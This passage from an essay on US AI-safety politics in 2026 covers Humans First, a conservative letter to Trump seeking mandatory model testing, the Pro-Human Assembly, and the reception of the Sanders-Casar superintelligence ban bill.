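Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the original plan was a great idea in theory but "just wasn't going to work", because the left and right use different words and organise in different ways. According to Transformer, the criticism also played a significant part. Trump listened to several of the critics, and he distrusts groups that are friendly with Democrats. Both explanations are plausible. Kremer had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, although she took no part in the attack, and many progressives would have found it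 hard to work under the same name as her.

Allen is the clearest case of someone in these circles leaving. He wanted a movement outside the parties, and he quit over the split because the alliance had become too narrow for him.

The Declaration kept gaining names, while a cross-party organisation with similar aims lasted about a month. This may be because Bannon and Rice can sign it once and never speak to each other, whereas the members of a campaign group have to agree every week about slogans, staff, donors and which politicians to praise.

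Becoming openly conservative didn't satisfy Humans First's critics. In August 2026, Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* reported that conservative outlets were disavowing the group. A source familiar with the administration said that nobody in the group had any access or influence in the White House. In October, the group published an "America First AI Policy" that proposed export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Few of the progressives who had been in the church hall in March would have joined a campaign for visa restrictions.

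### The letter of May 2026

On 18 May 2026, Humans First published a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser. According to Axios' *Scoop*, they compared the most powerful AI systems to nuclear technology and aviation. They asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous systems before anyone deploys them.

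This demand is weaker than the Statement's. It covers deployment but not development. Government officials would decide whether a system was safe without needing scientists to agree, and the public would have no veto. The letter criticizes "unelected elites" who experiment on people, much as FLI had criticized "unelected tech leaders" in 2023, but it would give the decision to Trump's administration.

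Bannon saw the letter as an advance rather than a retreat. He told Axios that it "takes us next level" because it asked for mandatory testing and government approval. It did go further than the Statement in one way. FLI hadn't said who should enforce the Statement, whereas the letter named a power that the government should use and was addressed to the man who could start using it. Wanting approval for today's systems is also compatible with wanting a prohibition on superintelligence. Bannon had signed the Declaration, with its prohibition, only two months earlier.

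But the letter also suggests that Trump's supporters may not have all agreed on a prohibition. Humans First didn't ask for one, perhaps because its organisers believed that Trump would never accept it or that some of the 60 signatories wouldn't.

The letter from sixty of Trump's loyal allies made the weaker demand of compulsory tests, but that month Trump shelved even a plan for voluntary ones. His officials had prepared an executive order under which companies could submit their best models for security testing up to 90 days before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it. Three days after the letter appeared, Trump said he had backed off because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had led a last-minute push against the order.

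### The Pro-Human Assembly

FLI brought much of the coalition together in public on 15 September 2026, at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the advertised speakers included Bannon and two other signatories of the Statement, Gordon-Levitt and Walter Kim. The list also included Sanders; the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn; the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; several union leaders; Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic over safety; and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot.

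The timing was good for FLI because three days earlier Amodei had called for a slowdown and other chief executives had agreed with him. Bannon told Curi that "the Oligarchs" were finally having to admit they had lied about the dangers of going faster.

Sanders said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. He also called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing" shortly before Trump's former strategist took the same stage, Curi reported from the event. Sanders and the strategist agreed about the power of the technology companies but not about China.

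The approaching midterm elections gave them another reason to split. Weingarten told Curi she hoped Democratic politicians would promise to give safety and innovation equal importance, and that this would help turn the election in their favor. Kremer's group, by contrast, wanted to persuade a Republican president that his own voters cared about AI. Both strategies could put pressure on Congress, but Weingarten's, if it worked as she hoped, would do so partly by defeating Republicans.

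FLI's allies were also taking up other work. Aguirre co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body of more than 50 organisations from four continents. Its plans include coordinating policy, designing safer AI systems and working with countries other than the United States and China. Prohibiting superintelligence is not one of its five areas of work.

### Who supported the Sanders-Casar bill?

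The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act gave the Statement's signatories a chance to support an actual prohibition. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office named no outside supporters when it announced the bill on 3 September 2026, and Roll Call named none when the sponsors released the text on 23 September. Some signatories may have backed it elsewhere, but the sponsors didn't present it as the coalition's bill.

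Steinhauser, who had signed the May letter with Bannon, wanted something more measured and didn't endorse the ban. He did support strong action, and three weeks earlier had published an article calling on Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end the competition. He may have wanted an agreement with China first, like the people who complained to Casar about a pause that bound only Americans.

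Bannon's position on the bill is less clear. Curi's reports on the Assembly, where Sanders promised to introduce the bill the following week, give Bannon's views on chips and oligarchs but not on the bill. He had twice signed a demand for a prohibition, so he could support one without contradicting himself. But he preferred presidential action to legislation, and a bill from two of the most left-wing members of Congress would have been awkward for him to promote.

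Other signatories had reasons to differ over the bill's text. Its permanent ban goes further than the conditional one in the statement Bengio signed, though it might suit Moore better. Neither man's signature on the statement shows whether he supports or opposes the bill.

Sanders's staff nearly made that mistake in March. Their draft bill to halt AI data centre construction attributed the Statement's sentence to Hinton, Bengio and "other technology leaders", and did not mention Bannon, Moore or Prince Harry in that passage. But neither Hinton nor Bengio had asked for a halt to data centres by signing the Statement, which would let companies build as many as they liked.
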